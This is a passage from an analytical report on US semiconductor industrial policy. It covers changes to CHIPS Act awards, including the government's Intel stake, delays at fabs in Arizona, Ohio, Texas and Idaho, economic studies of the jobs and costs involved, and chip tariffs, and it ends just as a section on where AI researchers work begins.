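In March 2025 President Trump called on Congress to scrap the act, then ordered officials to negotiate better deals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June that public money should make up 4% or less of a project's value. TSMC and Micron got below that level by announcing larger investments. Neither gave up any money, and Micron's award rose by $275 million. Samsung's award was 12.8% of a planned $37 billion, so it would have to invest almost $120 billion to reach 4% without a cut to its award.

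By April 2026 Commerce had amended its agreements with 14 companies. Most of the changes were small, such as dropping a requirement to provide childcare for employees. Commerce also removed profit sharing from two projects and revised it for a third.

Intel's amendment was much larger. On 22 August 2025 the company signed a stock and warrant agreement with Commerce, according to a securities filing by Intel (2025), and five days later the two amended the award itself. The government bought 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, as Intel announced:

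433.3 million × $20.47 ≈ $8.9 billion.

The US government acquired 9.9% of Intel using money the company was already due to receive, with $5.7 billion from its CHIPS Act award and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program. Intel had received about $2.2 billion of its CHIPS award before the deal.

In return, Commerce removed every milestone that Intel had not yet reached. Intel's six projects now count as complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Commerce found that Intel had already spent that much and treated all six as complete on the day of the amendment, although Intel had postponed the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030. Intel no longer has to report progress on the old milestones. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, the deal also removed the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the money Intel had already received.

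The government has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It holds a five-year warrant to buy up to another 5% of the company at $20 a share, but it can use this only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%. Intel's finance chief said the arrangement was meant to discourage a sale of that business. At the July 2026 share price, selling control of it would let the government make roughly $18 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

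### Should the government own shares?

The financial argument for equity has become much stronger since the deal. On 15 July 2026 the government's Intel shares were worth $44.6 billion. After subtracting the $8.9 billion price and the earlier $2.2 billion, the paper profit was $33.5 billion, more than all the direct funding Commerce had awarded under the act. An ordinary grant would have left that gain with Intel's other shareholders. Supporters can also point to the warrant, because a foreign takeover of Intel's fabs would leave the country without an American foundry for leading-edge chips.

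But the profit depends on Intel's share price, and the government would have to sell its shares to collect it. A rise in the share price also does not mean that a fab gets built. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service warn of inefficiency and favouritism. Commerce also has a conflict of interest, because it now owns part of Intel while deciding when to pay TSMC and Samsung, which compete with Intel for foundry orders. Intel warned investors that the stake could hurt its foreign sales and limit its access to future grants, according to Reuters' *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants* (2025). It also said that a court, Congress or a later administration might void the deal.

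A grant offsets the higher cost of building in the United States, but selling shares at a fair price does not, because the company gives up equity worth as much as the cash it receives. Such a sale can still help a company that is short of money. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said at the time of the deal, "I don't need the grant."

Removing the milestones is harder to defend than buying the shares. Commerce could have taken the shares and kept the milestones, which would have given it a claim on Intel's profits and a way to withhold payment if the fabs fell further behind. Instead, Intel, the largest recipient of direct funding, has no remaining obligation under its award to finish the fabs, and GAO had to leave the company out of its count of milestones.

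### Awards for minerals and magnets

Commerce has since asked other companies for equity too, which it had not done when it set the earlier awards. GAO lists five companies that received awards between August 2025 and mid-July 2026:

| Company | Direct funding | Purpose | Equity for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Rare Earth | $277 million, plus a $1.3 billion loan | Rare earth mining and processing, metals and magnets | Shares worth $277 million and warrants worth $302 million |
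| Bosch | $225 million | Silicon-carbide power chips | None reported |
| Crucible Metals | $210 million | Refining several critical minerals | Yes, amount secret |
| Vulcan Elements | $50 million | Magnets | Yes, amount secret |
| Powerex | $3 million | Packaging power chips | None reported |

About 70% of this direct funding, and all of the loan, went to minerals and magnets. Earlier awards for materials had paid for products closer to the chip, such as glass, filters and polysilicon, the raw material of wafers. The Commerce Department had reopened its funding notice for suppliers in October 2025 and removed the cap on project size.

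The new awards address a real weakness, US dependence on Chinese rare earths, but magnets made from these also go into cars, weapons and much else, and a fab needs few of them. None of the nine new projects will make or package AI accelerators. The projects make the United States less exposed to Chinese export bans but do almost nothing about its dependence on Taiwan for chips.

### The cancelled research programmes

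Commerce has cancelled $7.8 billion in awards from the $11 billion for research. The largest, $7.4 billion, was for Natcast, a non-profit that Commerce had chosen to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center. The centre was to give companies and universities shared access to equipment that few could afford alone. Natcast had signed up 200 members and awarded $825 million for an EUV lithography research centre in New York. It was also planning a facility in Arizona where researchers could make trial versions of new chips.

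In August 2025 Commerce declared the agreement void. The Justice Department's lawyers had concluded that federal law did not allow Commerce to create a corporation like Natcast, reversing their earlier advice. Natcast dismissed its staff the next month. Commerce recovered most of the money, but GAO puts the loss at $64.1 million in closing costs and at least two years of planning.

Commerce says the changes align the research with the administration's priorities. The legal opinion was a reason to replace Natcast, but not to do so without a plan for the centre's work. In April 2026 Commerce issued a charter to run the centre itself. A month later it had not contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which the law requires it to involve.

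The packaging programme matters more for AI chips, which still depend on packaging in Taiwan. Commerce had awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University. It cancelled one of these awards in April 2026 and was still deciding about the other two in July. One recipient kept meeting milestones from May 2025 but was not paid for them, and it stopped work in February 2026. Companies that are borrowing to build fabs on the strength of similar promises could also go unpaid.

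Commerce also ended a $285 million award for an institute that was developing digital twins, computer models that follow a real production line and help engineers improve it. As part of the government's own research, Commerce had begun 65 projects on measurement and standards, and 64 were continuing in May 2026. These projects account for $347 million of the research spending so far, which totals $507 million, or about 5% of the research budget.

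Some of the remaining funding is now going to companies in exchange for equity. SandboxAQ will receive $500 million to search for new chip materials with AI, I-Pulse $250 million for silicon-carbide chips that can work in harsh conditions, and xLight $150 million for its EUV light source. The Commerce Department has also announced preliminary awards of about $2 billion for quantum computing and $874 million for the compute supply chain. The xLight project could improve lithography, but quantum computers will not replace AI accelerators from Taiwan in the next few years.

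GAO could not tell from Commerce's public statements how the three final awards and the quantum awards fit the programmes Congress required. It recommended that Commerce draw up detailed plans for the technology centre, for the packaging programme, and for restoring an advisory committee of industry and research experts, which lapsed in November 2025. Commerce agreed, and GAO wants it to finish by August 2027.

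## Progress of the American chip factories

By December 2026, TSMC's first Arizona fab and Intel's newest one, both in the Phoenix area, were producing advanced logic chips in volume. Most of the other American plants that matter for AI should open between 2027 and 2030, usually later than their owners first announced.

| Plant | Product | First announced opening | Current date | In volume production? |
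|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | Logic, 4 nm | 2024 | Opened late 2024 | Yes |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Logic, 3 nm | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | No |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | Logic, 2 nm and A16 | By 2030 | By 2030 | No |
| TSMC Arizona, first packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Before 2029 | Before 2029 | No |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | Logic, 18A | 2024 | Opened late 2025 | Yes |
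| Intel Ohio, first fab | Logic | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 | No |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | Logic, 2 nm | Late 2024 | 2026, with high volumes in 2027 | Not before 2027 |
| Micron Idaho, first new fab | DRAM | 2025 | Mid-2027 | No |
| Micron New York, first fab | DRAM | 2028 | 2030 | No |
| SK Hynix Indiana | HBM stacking | Late 2028 | Late 2028 | No |
| Amkor Arizona | Advanced packaging | 2025–2026 | Early 2028 | No |

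TSMC gave its current dates during 2026. The other companies gave theirs between April 2024 and early 2026.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026. Its two Phoenix campuses cover 2,000 acres and will eventually use processes from 4 nm to A14, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). At the ceremony, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, spoke of an additional $100 billion, and President Trump put the company's total investment at $365 billion. Wei had already announced that $100 billion in July, so Trump's total counts it twice. TSMC told Reuters that its official figure remains $265 billion (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026), but a White House official stood by $365 billion.

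Even the planned $265 billion has no timetable. Asked about the schedule in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it would "depend on the market situation". TSMC cannot have spent anything close to that sum in Arizona so far. It spent $167 billion on capital projects worldwide in the five years to 2025, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and its budget for 2026 is at most $64 billion. The total is at most $231 billion, and much of it went to Taiwan.

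The project began in 2020 as a single $12 billion fab. By TSMC's account, the plan before July 2026 had grown to six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. The July money should pay for about four more fabs and packaging plants combined, bringing the total of both to 12.

Only the first fab is making chips for customers. Apple expects it to produce more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That is less output than it may seem, because a phone or watch contains several chips, many of them small. The fab also makes Blackwell processor dies for Nvidia, and AMD has tested server processors made there.

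TSMC finished the building for its second fab in 2025 and is now installing machines. Wei said on the company's October 2026 earnings call that it expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. The third fab is under construction and should receive its first machines in September 2027, according to Chen. If it goes from first machines to volume production in nine to twelve months, as the second fab is expected to, it could start around the middle of 2028, before TSMC's official deadline of 2030. However, its 2 nm process is newer and may take longer to get right. TSMC began early work on the fourth fab in spring 2026 and has not given a production date for the fifth.

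Arizona gets each process years after Taiwan does. TSMC began volume production at 3 nm in Taiwan at the end of 2022, more than four and a half years before it is due to do so in Phoenix. It started 2 nm production in Taiwan in late 2025 and plans to start A14 there in 2028, but has not set a year for A14 in Arizona. Nvidia plans to be moving from 3 nm to A16 by 2028, when the second Arizona fab should be running well.

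TSMC is keeping its centre of production in Taiwan. It plans 13 new fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years and five or six abroad, some of them in Japan and Germany. It has started looking at sites in Texas and is discussing cooperation with Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk plans there, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any shared plant itself.

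TSMC's packaging plant in north Phoenix could do more to secure the American chip supply than another fab, because wafers made in Arizona would no longer have to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC broke ground on the plant in the spring and intends to offer CoWoS packaging there before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The company has not announced how many accelerators the plant will be able to package.

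### Intel and Samsung

Intel announced two new Arizona fabs in March 2021. The first, Fab 52, has been making chips on the 18A process since late 2025, about a year behind the original plan. So far these are mainly Intel's own processors for PCs and servers. Fab 52 gives the United States a source of leading-edge logic chips at home, but it will not ease the shortage of AI accelerators until outside designers place large orders.

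The Ohio project is doing much worse. In January 2022 Intel promised to spend $20 billion on two fabs and to open them in 2025. It now expects to finish the first in 2030 and start production there in 2030 or 2031. By the end of 2024 it had spent about $3.7 billion of a budget that had risen to $28 billion. In July 2025 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he would slow construction further until demand justified building faster.

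When the Commerce Department announced Intel's award in 2024, it assigned about $1.5 billion to the Ohio site, to be paid as work advanced. An August 2025 amendment removed Intel's milestones, so the payments can't be used to judge how close the fab is to opening.

Samsung put up its building in Taylor, Texas, largely on time but then left it without most of its machines. It had announced the $17 billion plant in November 2021 to make chips at around 4 nm, but found too few customers for them. Samsung switched the plan to 2 nm, and the project revived when Tesla signed a contract in July 2025. Tesla wants the chips mainly for cars and robots, and Musk does not expect high volumes before 2027. If the yield is good, Taylor could also become the first real American alternative to TSMC for data centre accelerators, though Samsung's earlier trouble finding customers is a reason for doubt.

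### Memory and packaging

Micron, the only American maker of HBM, is building two fabs next to its headquarters in Boise, Idaho. It expects the first wafers from one in mid-2027 and hopes to open the other by the end of 2028. It broke ground in New York in January 2026. In June 2025 it raised its pledged investment in the United States to about $200 billion, including research. It spent less than $14 billion on capital projects worldwide in its 2025 fiscal year, and at that rate the pledge would take more than 14 years to fulfill.

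Micron's Idaho fabs will make DRAM dies, but to turn them into HBM the company must also thin, stack and connect them, which it does in Asia. It has promised to bring HBM packaging to the United States. SK Hynix will package HBM in West Lafayette, Indiana, from late 2028, using dies from South Korea. The Indiana plant will protect American buyers against a shortage of stacking capacity, but it will do little to help them if supply from Korea is interrupted.

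Amkor could be the first to package large numbers of accelerators in Arizona. It announced a $2 billion plant in November 2023, then moved to a larger site and raised the budget to $7 billion. It plans to finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, about two years later than the smaller plant would have opened. TSMC agreed in 2024 to work with Amkor on packaging in Arizona, including CoWoS, so the two companies may share the work.

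### Why the plants are late

Demand explains more of the factories' progress and delays than any other factor. Samsung waited for a customer, and Intel slowed its Ohio project because it had too few orders for the fabs it already owned. Strong demand sped up TSMC's second fab. TSMC had first promised it for 2026 and then postponed it to 2028, but in January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged it to hurry, Focus Taiwan reported. The AI boom had grown, while the site, the local workforce and most of the rules had stayed the same.

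American plants still take longer to build than Taiwanese ones, despite strong demand. In October 2026 TSMC announced an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, that would start production in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. The second Arizona fab will take nearly five years from announcement to production. TSMC may have prepared the Tainan site before announcing the fab, which would make the real gap somewhat smaller.

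In July 2023 TSMC postponed its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025. It blamed a shortage of workers who could install an advanced fab's machines and pipework, and said it would bring in technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's building unions accused the company of poor management and lax safety, and asked Congress to block about 500 visas. Each side's account served its own interests, since TSMC wanted its own people on the site and the unions wanted the jobs. In December 2023 they reached an agreement on training, safety and the use of foreign specialists.

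The fab then reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, meeting the target year TSMC had set in 2020. The shortage of workers may still have been real. The technicians from Taiwan may be the reason the fab made up the lost time, but the agreement with the unions came in the same period, and the two effects can't be separated. Recruiting experienced workers should be easier for later fabs, although TSMC, Intel and Amkor are all building around Phoenix and competing for the same electricians and pipefitters.

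The timing of the CHIPS Act awards suggests that slow federal funding was not the main cause of the delays. The final contracts did come late, and Intel named slow funding as one reason for an early delay in Ohio. But Intel postponed the Ohio fab by about four more years just three months after it received its final award in November 2024. TSMC got its first Arizona fab into production at about the time its own award became final.

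**Environmental review.** Micron's New York site contained wetlands, so the company needed an environmental impact statement and a federal permit to fill them. In October 2024, Congress exempted many CHIPS Act projects from such reviews, but generally only if construction began by the end of that year. Micron had hoped to begin building in 2024. The final statement, released in November 2025, moved the first fab's opening from 2028 to 2030.

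The review probably accounts for only part of those two years, and Micron's own choices for the rest. The statement allowed about four years for construction instead of three, partly because building workers were scarce. Micron had meanwhile decided to build its second Idaho fab first, where it already had staff and research laboratories, and moved part of its federal award there from New York. Micron may well be the unnamed company in GAO's audit that postponed two projects for a similar reason.

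Permits have taken much less time in Arizona, where TSMC's site is dry and already has fabs on it, making it easier to approve than a wetland. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits to build its fourth fab and first packaging plant, and by late April it had started early work on both. It had begun building its third fab ahead of schedule in 2025, after getting an air permit that it had asked the federal government to help speed up, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025).

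### How much of American demand could the plants meet?

No official forecast answers this for AI accelerators, but a rough calculation is possible. The number of dies of area S that fit on a round wafer of diameter d is approximately

πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S),

where the second term allows for the incomplete dies at the edge. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, and a large accelerator die measures about 800 square millimetres, which gives 65 dies. Suppose 70% are usable, including those with faulty parts switched off. With two dies in each accelerator, one wafer then yields about 23 accelerators.

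Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, which at that rate would need only about 22,000 wafers a month. If Nvidia accounts for 60% of the accelerator wafers that American designers order, and American companies buy 75% of the chips made from those wafers, American demand is about 27,500 wafers a month.

TSMC expects its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by 55% to 60% a year until 2029. Part of that growth will come from higher prices and more packaging, so this estimate assumes that the number of wafers used for accelerators grows by 40% a year. TSMC said in 2022 that its first two Arizona fabs would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 25,000 a month each. The estimate assumes that the second fab averages 20,000 a month in 2028, while it is still ramping up, and that the second, third and fourth each make 25,000 a month in 2030. Apple, AMD and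 others will also want these wafers, so it assumes that half go to accelerators.

| Wafers a month | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| American demand for accelerators | 54,000 | 106,000 |
| Arizona capacity at 3 nm and below | 20,000 | 75,000 |
| Arizona wafers used for accelerators | 10,000 | 37,500 |
| Share of American demand | 19% | 35% |

The calculation leaves out the first fab, because its 4 nm process will be too old for most new accelerators by 2028. It also leaves out Intel and Samsung, which have not yet announced a large order for data centre accelerators at their American plants. If they won orders for a combined 10,000 wafers a month, the share in 2030 would rise by nine percentage points.

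Other assumptions give very different results. If wafer demand grew by 56% a year, the rate TSMC forecasts for revenue, the shares would fall to 15% in 2028 and 23% in 2030. If the fourth fab were not ready by 2030, the share that year would be 24% even if demand grew more slowly. But AI companies could outbid phone makers for Arizona wafers, and if they took all of them, the 2030 share would double.

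The 35% figure is probably a little high. In 2025 Wei expected about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below to be in Arizona once the six fabs then planned were complete. If American companies buy 75% of the world's accelerators, and TSMC uses the same share of its wafers for accelerators at all its sites, 30% of capacity would cover 40% of American demand for accelerators. But two of the six fabs will probably not be running at full volume in 2030.

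All these shares refer to processor dies. In 2028 most of the dies will still need packaging in Taiwan, unless Amkor ramps up production within months of opening its plant. By 2030 packaging should be less of a problem and memory a bigger one. If each accelerator has as much memory as Nvidia's Rubin, the 23 accelerators from one wafer need about 2,200 HBM dies. A DRAM wafer supplies about 370 dies, assuming a die size of 120 square millimetres and a yield of 70%, so each processor wafer requires about six memory wafers.

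Arizona's 37,500 wafers a month would need about 225,000 wafers of DRAM, more than two very large memory fabs could make even if they produced nothing else. Micron's American fabs will also have to supply ordinary servers and PCs. If those fabs devoted 50,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2030 and Micron could stack the dies in the United States, American-made memory would be enough for about 8% of the accelerators that American companies want, and the rest would still depend on memory from Asia.

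## Economic studies of jobs, costs and causes

The leading estimate is that the CHIPS Act added 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in chip manufacturing, but most of the industry's job gains had disappeared by early 2025. Nobody has yet shown how many of the new fabs would have been built without the law.

### How difference-in-differences works

Difference-in-differences compares the change in places that the CHIPS Act affected with the change in places that it did not. Suppose counties with fabs averaged 900 chip jobs before the law and 1,050 after it, while similar counties without fabs went from 300 to 340. The estimated effect is

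(1,050 − 900) − (340 − 300) = 110 jobs.

Subtracting the 40 removes growth that would have happened anyway, provided both groups would otherwise have gained the same number of jobs. Economists can check whether employment in the two groups followed the same trend before the law, but not whether it would have continued to without the law. A refined method, synthetic difference-in-differences, gives more weight to comparison counties whose earlier trend matches that of the affected counties.

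### Jobs across the country

In *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025) applied this method to county employment records from 2015 to early 2025, making two comparisons. The figures below come from the final version of June 2026, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Counties with chip facilities, against other high-technology counties | Counties with fabs, against counties with other chip facilities |
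|---|---|---|
| Affected counties | 149 | 83 |
| Comparison counties | 752 | 66 |
| Added chip jobs per county | 110 (41 to 179) | 180 (77 to 283) |
| Increase in chip jobs | 12.7% | 11.8% |
| Direct jobs nationally | 16,400 | 14,900 |
| Added construction jobs per county | 136 | 203 |
| Indirect jobs nationally | 30,700 | 15,100 |

The national totals are the effect per county multiplied by the number of affected counties. This assumes that counties did not take jobs from one another. The confidence intervals are consistent with about 6,000 to 27,000 direct jobs. Before the law passed, the Semiconductor Industry Association had forecast 42,000.

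The estimate of indirect jobs is less certain. NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* (2026), a summary of an earlier draft, reported twice as many indirect jobs as direct ones, but that ratio is only the upper end of the range in the final version. Most of the indirect jobs are in construction and may end when the buildings are finished. Suppliers of other inputs gained 54 jobs per county in one comparison and lost 48 in the other.

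### Did the law cause the hiring?

Almost all the added jobs appeared between June 2021, when the Senate passed an early version of the bill, and August 2022, when President Biden signed the final one. Erten and colleagues conclude that companies hired because they expected subsidies. In the three trading days around the bill's introduction in May 2021, shares in chip companies with American plants rose 2.7% more than overall market movements would predict, but they barely reacted to the final vote. At a July 2021 press conference with the Commerce Secretary and the bill's sponsor, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries announced about 1,000 new jobs.

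Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, a Harvard economist who commented on the study, doubts that the comparison counties are very informative. They had fewer than 3,000 chip jobs between them, so their chip employment would have stayed near zero whatever happened to the industry. In the example above, this is like subtracting nothing instead of 40. He compared the chip industry with other high-technology industries instead and found that chip employment did grow unusually fast after May 2021.

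But the global chip shortage could explain that growth just as well as the law could. Chodorow-Reich found that employment in Germany's electronics industry rose at about the same time, after he removed jumps caused by changes in how the statistics office classifies companies. Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already acute by late 2020, months before American hiring accelerated, and that Canadian chip employment only recovered to its earlier level. Neither comparison is conclusive, because Canada's industry is small and Germany's figures depend on how the reclassifications are handled. Chodorow-Reich also suggests that the shortage may have led companies to expand and the promised subsidies may have persuaded them to do so in the United States.

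Pinelopi Goldberg, the other discussant, objects that the jobs did not last. National chip employment rose from about 185,000 to 203,000, then fell to about 190,000 by early 2025 as Intel laid off workers, leaving only about 5,000 of the 18,000 added jobs. The estimates of 110 and 180 jobs are averages over nearly four years, so they include the peak and only the start of the decline.

The study's data also has gaps. The government withholds employment figures for counties where they might reveal one company's workforce, and these counties held about a quarter of all chip jobs in May 2021. Erten and colleagues counted the missing figures as zero. In a simpler version of the calculation, excluding them instead raised the estimate from 106 jobs per county to 177. The study also does not cover new fabs in counties that previously had no chip facilities.

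### What happened around Phoenix

In *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston working paper from August 2026, Wu and Liu studied Maricopa County, the site of TSMC's and Intel's Arizona fabs. For each of 11 industries, they built a synthetic Maricopa, a weighted average of counties that had employed similar numbers of people in that industry. They chose from the 40 closest matches and excluded neighbouring counties and those with chip investments above $10 billion. The comparison runs from April 2021, when TSMC broke ground, to the end of 2025.

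Chip manufacturing employment showed no measurable gain. TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people by early 2025, but Intel was cutting its workforce, and in 2025 the county had about 1,300 fewer chip jobs than its synthetic counterpart. It had 14,900 more construction jobs than the counterpart that year and 11,600 more jobs in supply industries. Over the whole period, more than 80% of the supply jobs were in wholesale trade and technical services. Specialised suppliers often have to build a new plant to move production. Until enough fabs are running nearby, it is cheaper for them to ship materials from Taiwan and employ a sales and support team in Phoenix.

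The estimates for construction are more reliable than those for suppliers, because only four of the eight supply industries showed a statistically significant gain, even on the less demanding of two tests. The recovery from the pandemic also complicates the estimates, since it began just as TSMC started building. Wu and Liu checked whether remote work or population growth could explain the results and found little evidence that either did.

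They put the cost at about $550,000 in federal grants for each job in 2025, or nearly $1 million with the tax credit. Earlier studies of economic stimulus found costs of $22,000 to $125,000 per job. The $550,000 is probably too high, because it includes all of Intel's award, part of which was for Ohio, Oregon and New Mexico. Commerce had assigned about $3.9 billion of the award to Arizona. Adding TSMC's $6.6 billion gives $10.5 billion, or about $400,000 per job. That is still expensive for a jobs programme, although Congress passed the law mainly to secure the chip supply.

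According to EconoTimes, the White House said in December 2026 that TSMC's expansion would create more than 100,000 direct jobs, far more than Maricopa has gained so far. If each of the 12 planned fabs and packaging plants employed 3,000 people, they would employ 36,000, so most of the promised jobs would have to be in construction or elsewhere.

### What an American chip costs

Published comparisons with Taiwan range from a few per cent more to five times as much, largely because they measure different things.

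| What is compared | American cost relative to Taiwan | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Constructing the building and its facilities | 4 to 5 times | TSMC's finance chief, January 2023 |
| Building and running a fab for ten years | About 30% more | BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association, 2020 |
| Making a chip at an older TSMC plant near Portland | About 50% more | TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, 2022 |
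| Processing a wafer at TSMC Arizona | Less than 10% more | TechInsights, 2025 |
| Price that AMD pays for chips from TSMC Arizona | 5% to 20% more | AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, July 2025 |

A simple example shows how construction can cost four times as much while a wafer costs less than 10% more. Suppose a fab in Taiwan needs $2 billion of buildings and $14 billion of machines. In Arizona the buildings cost $8 billion, but the machines come from the same suppliers at the same price. The total rises from $16 billion to $22 billion, or 38%. Now suppose the company spreads the cost of buildings over 20 years and of machines over five. The annual charge rises from

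2/20 + 14/5 = $2.9 billion to 8/20 + 14/5 = $3.2 billion,

or about 10%. If this charge makes up 60% of the cost of a wafer, the wafer costs about 6% more.

The cost of a wafer depends more on how full the fab is than on where it is. If the same fab ran at half capacity, each wafer would account for twice as much of the annual charge and cost about 60% more. Chang's 50% figure comes from a small, old plant, so it is a poor guide to costs at a large new one with plenty of orders.

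Some of these sources also had a stake in the answer. TSMC was seeking federal money when its finance chief described American construction costs, and the Semiconductor Industry Association was lobbying for what became the CHIPS Act. The 2020 study attributed 40% to 70% of the cost gap to other governments' incentives. In the example above, a 35% tax credit would save $7.7 billion, more than the extra construction cost of $6 billion.

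AI companies could easily afford a 20% premium on wafers. A 3 nm wafer costs roughly $20,000 by common estimates, so the premium would be $4,000. If one wafer yields 23 accelerators, this adds about $174 to the cost of each, and they sell for around $40,000. The premium matters more to makers of cheap chips. Nvidia's main difficulty in Arizona is a lack of 3 nm and packaging capacity.

### Grants, tax credits and TSMC's growing pledges

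TSMC's pledges for Arizona grew as American policy and the chip market changed:

| Date | Total pledged | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | TSMC cited promises of government support, but Congress had passed no subsidy |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Four months after the CHIPS Act |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Commerce offered $6.6 billion in direct funding |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Trump was threatening chip tariffs, and AI demand was growing fast |
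| July 2026 | $265 billion | Six months after the announcement of a US–Taiwan trade deal |

Direct funding could have influenced TSMC's first three fabs, since it covers about 10% of their planned cost. It is a weak explanation for the next $200 billion, because TSMC's award did not grow. Intel announced $20 billion of fabs in Arizona in March 2021, which brought the two companies' pledges to $32 billion before the Senate passed the June 2021 bill. Congress had authorised chip subsidies by then but had not funded them, so some of the $32 billion may have depended on subsidies the companies expected.

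On $65 billion of qualifying spending, the investment tax credit would come to about $16 billion at the original 25% rate and $23 billion at 35%. The credit may also partly explain why TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab on 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the credit closes to new projects. TSMC would have had good reason to start early to meet the deadline even if it had already decided to build.

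### Chip tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

The current tariff gives AI companies little reason to buy American-made chips. Since January 2026 the United States has charged a 25% tariff on a narrow range of advanced logic chips, but not on imports for American data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that the country imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of the year, largely free of the tariff. A 25% tariff on all of them would have cost almost $36 billion, more than all the direct funding awarded under the CHIPS Act.

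The exemption may not last. The government was due to review it by 1 July but had published nothing by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a broad chip tariff was coming and that companies committed to American manufacturing would be exempt (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). The tariff was still a threat on 4 December, when Trump spoke of rates of up to 300% for companies without American plants (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*).

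Under the trade deal announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan promised credit guarantees of the same size. Lutnick counted the $100 billion that TSMC had added in March 2025 towards the investment total, so the deal did not cause all of it. In return for the investment and guarantees, a company building American fabs may import 2.5 times their planned capacity without paying the national-security tariffs on chips, and 1.5 times their capacity once they are finished. While building a fab for 25,000 wafers a month, a company could import the equivalent of 62,500 a month without paying those tariffs.

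This quota has little value while most AI chips enter tariff-free, but it would protect TSMC if the broad tariff took effect. In June Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, asked Washington to settle the quota and a list of exemptions first, and hoped the tariff would come as late as possible (中央社 CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026)).

The deal also set a general tariff of 15% on Taiwanese goods, but that tariff has since lost its legal basis. In July Washington set a 10% rate on certain Taiwanese products, which Cheng said was not final (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026)). On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed a tariff of up to 15% on Taiwanese goods, with exemptions that include semiconductors, according to 張 (2026), in *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣*. Taiwan's ruling party had expected the signed agreement to keep the rate at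 15%, while the opposition urged caution (應 (2026), in *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告 政院：有新進度將說明*). South Korean goods face a proposed tariff of up to 25%.

American policy can also drive investment away. Lee reports that Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK Hynix, dropped plans for two memory plants in New York worth about $45 billion. It had hoped to pay for them partly with profits from an expanded plant in China, but the US government had not approved the export of American machines to that plant. SK Hynix is still building its HBM packaging plant in Indiana, where it now plans to mass-produce next-generation HBM from the second half of 2029.

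### How much would companies have built anyway?

AI demand is the best explanation for the size of the recent pledges. It cannot explain the hiring in 2021, because the generative AI boom began after the CHIPS Act passed. But TSMC is also planning 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, where American subsidies do not apply, so it would probably be expanding quickly without them. Subsidies and tariff threats more likely affected how much of the expansion went to Arizona, and how soon. Taiwan's limited land and electricity, and customers' fear of a war there, would have pushed some of it abroad in any case.

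Economists have no good way yet to separate the effects of AI demand, the larger tax credit and the tariff threats. A handful of companies account for most of the investment, and all three reached them within about three years. Every new American fab that met the rules could claim the credit, so there is no similar group without it to use as a comparison. Comparing companies that won grants with companies that narrowly missed them would help. Bilge Erten said that a rough comparison of this kind still showed a rise in employment, though a smaller one. But it measured jobs, not investment, and it could not isolate the effect of the credit, which companies that missed a grant could still claim.

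If Congress lets the credit expire, a sharp fall in new American projects in 2027 would suggest that the credit had mattered, provided companies kept starting fabs in Taiwan, Japan and Germany. Some of the fall would only reflect projects that companies had rushed to begin in 2026, so economists would need several years of data to separate the two effects.

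## Where AI researchers come from and where they work

In 2025, more authors at NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, worked in China than in the United States, which had been well ahead three years earlier. The United States still draws researchers from all over the world, whereas China relies almost entirely on people who earned their undergraduate degrees there.

### Authors at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025

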